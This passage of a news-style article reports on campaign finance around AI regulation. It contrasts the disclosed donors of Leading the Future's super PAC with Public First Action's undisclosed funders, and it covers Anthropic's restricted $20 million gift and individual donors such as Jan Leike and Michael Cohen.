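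Leading the Future replies that it wants a single federal standard instead of differing state laws. Public First Action calls this a cover for opposing regulation altogether. OpenAI says that it is staying out of the midterms and that the Brockmans donate in a personal capacity. That distinction is legally valid, but it is unlikely to reassure a candidate whose opponents they fund. On lobbying more generally, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Bloomberg Government that AI would affect all walks of life and that "everyone should care about AI policy".

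The AI safety side faces a different criticism, that it hides its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. The group's only publicly known donor, Anthropic, had given $20 million on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from other donors, whom voters could not identify. Anthropic's gift may still have helped indirectly by paying for other work and freeing unrestricted donations for campaigns.

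Six people had given directly to the super PACs, which made their donations public. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that routing money through a 501(c)(4) group "seems pretty standard" and that he had donated to counteract the industry's political spending. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors as a matter of policy. Its spokesman said the group was amplifying public demand for safeguards in an election that opponents of regulation were trying to buy.

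Transformer found it ironic that Public First Action, which campaigns for transparency from AI companies, kept its own funders secret while Leading the Future's super PAC named all its donors. Leading the Future also funds a 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI, which almost certainly has undisclosed donors of its own. But according to Transformer, Build American AI was not Leading the Future's main tool for influencing elections, whereas Public First Action was passing anonymous money directly to super PACs.
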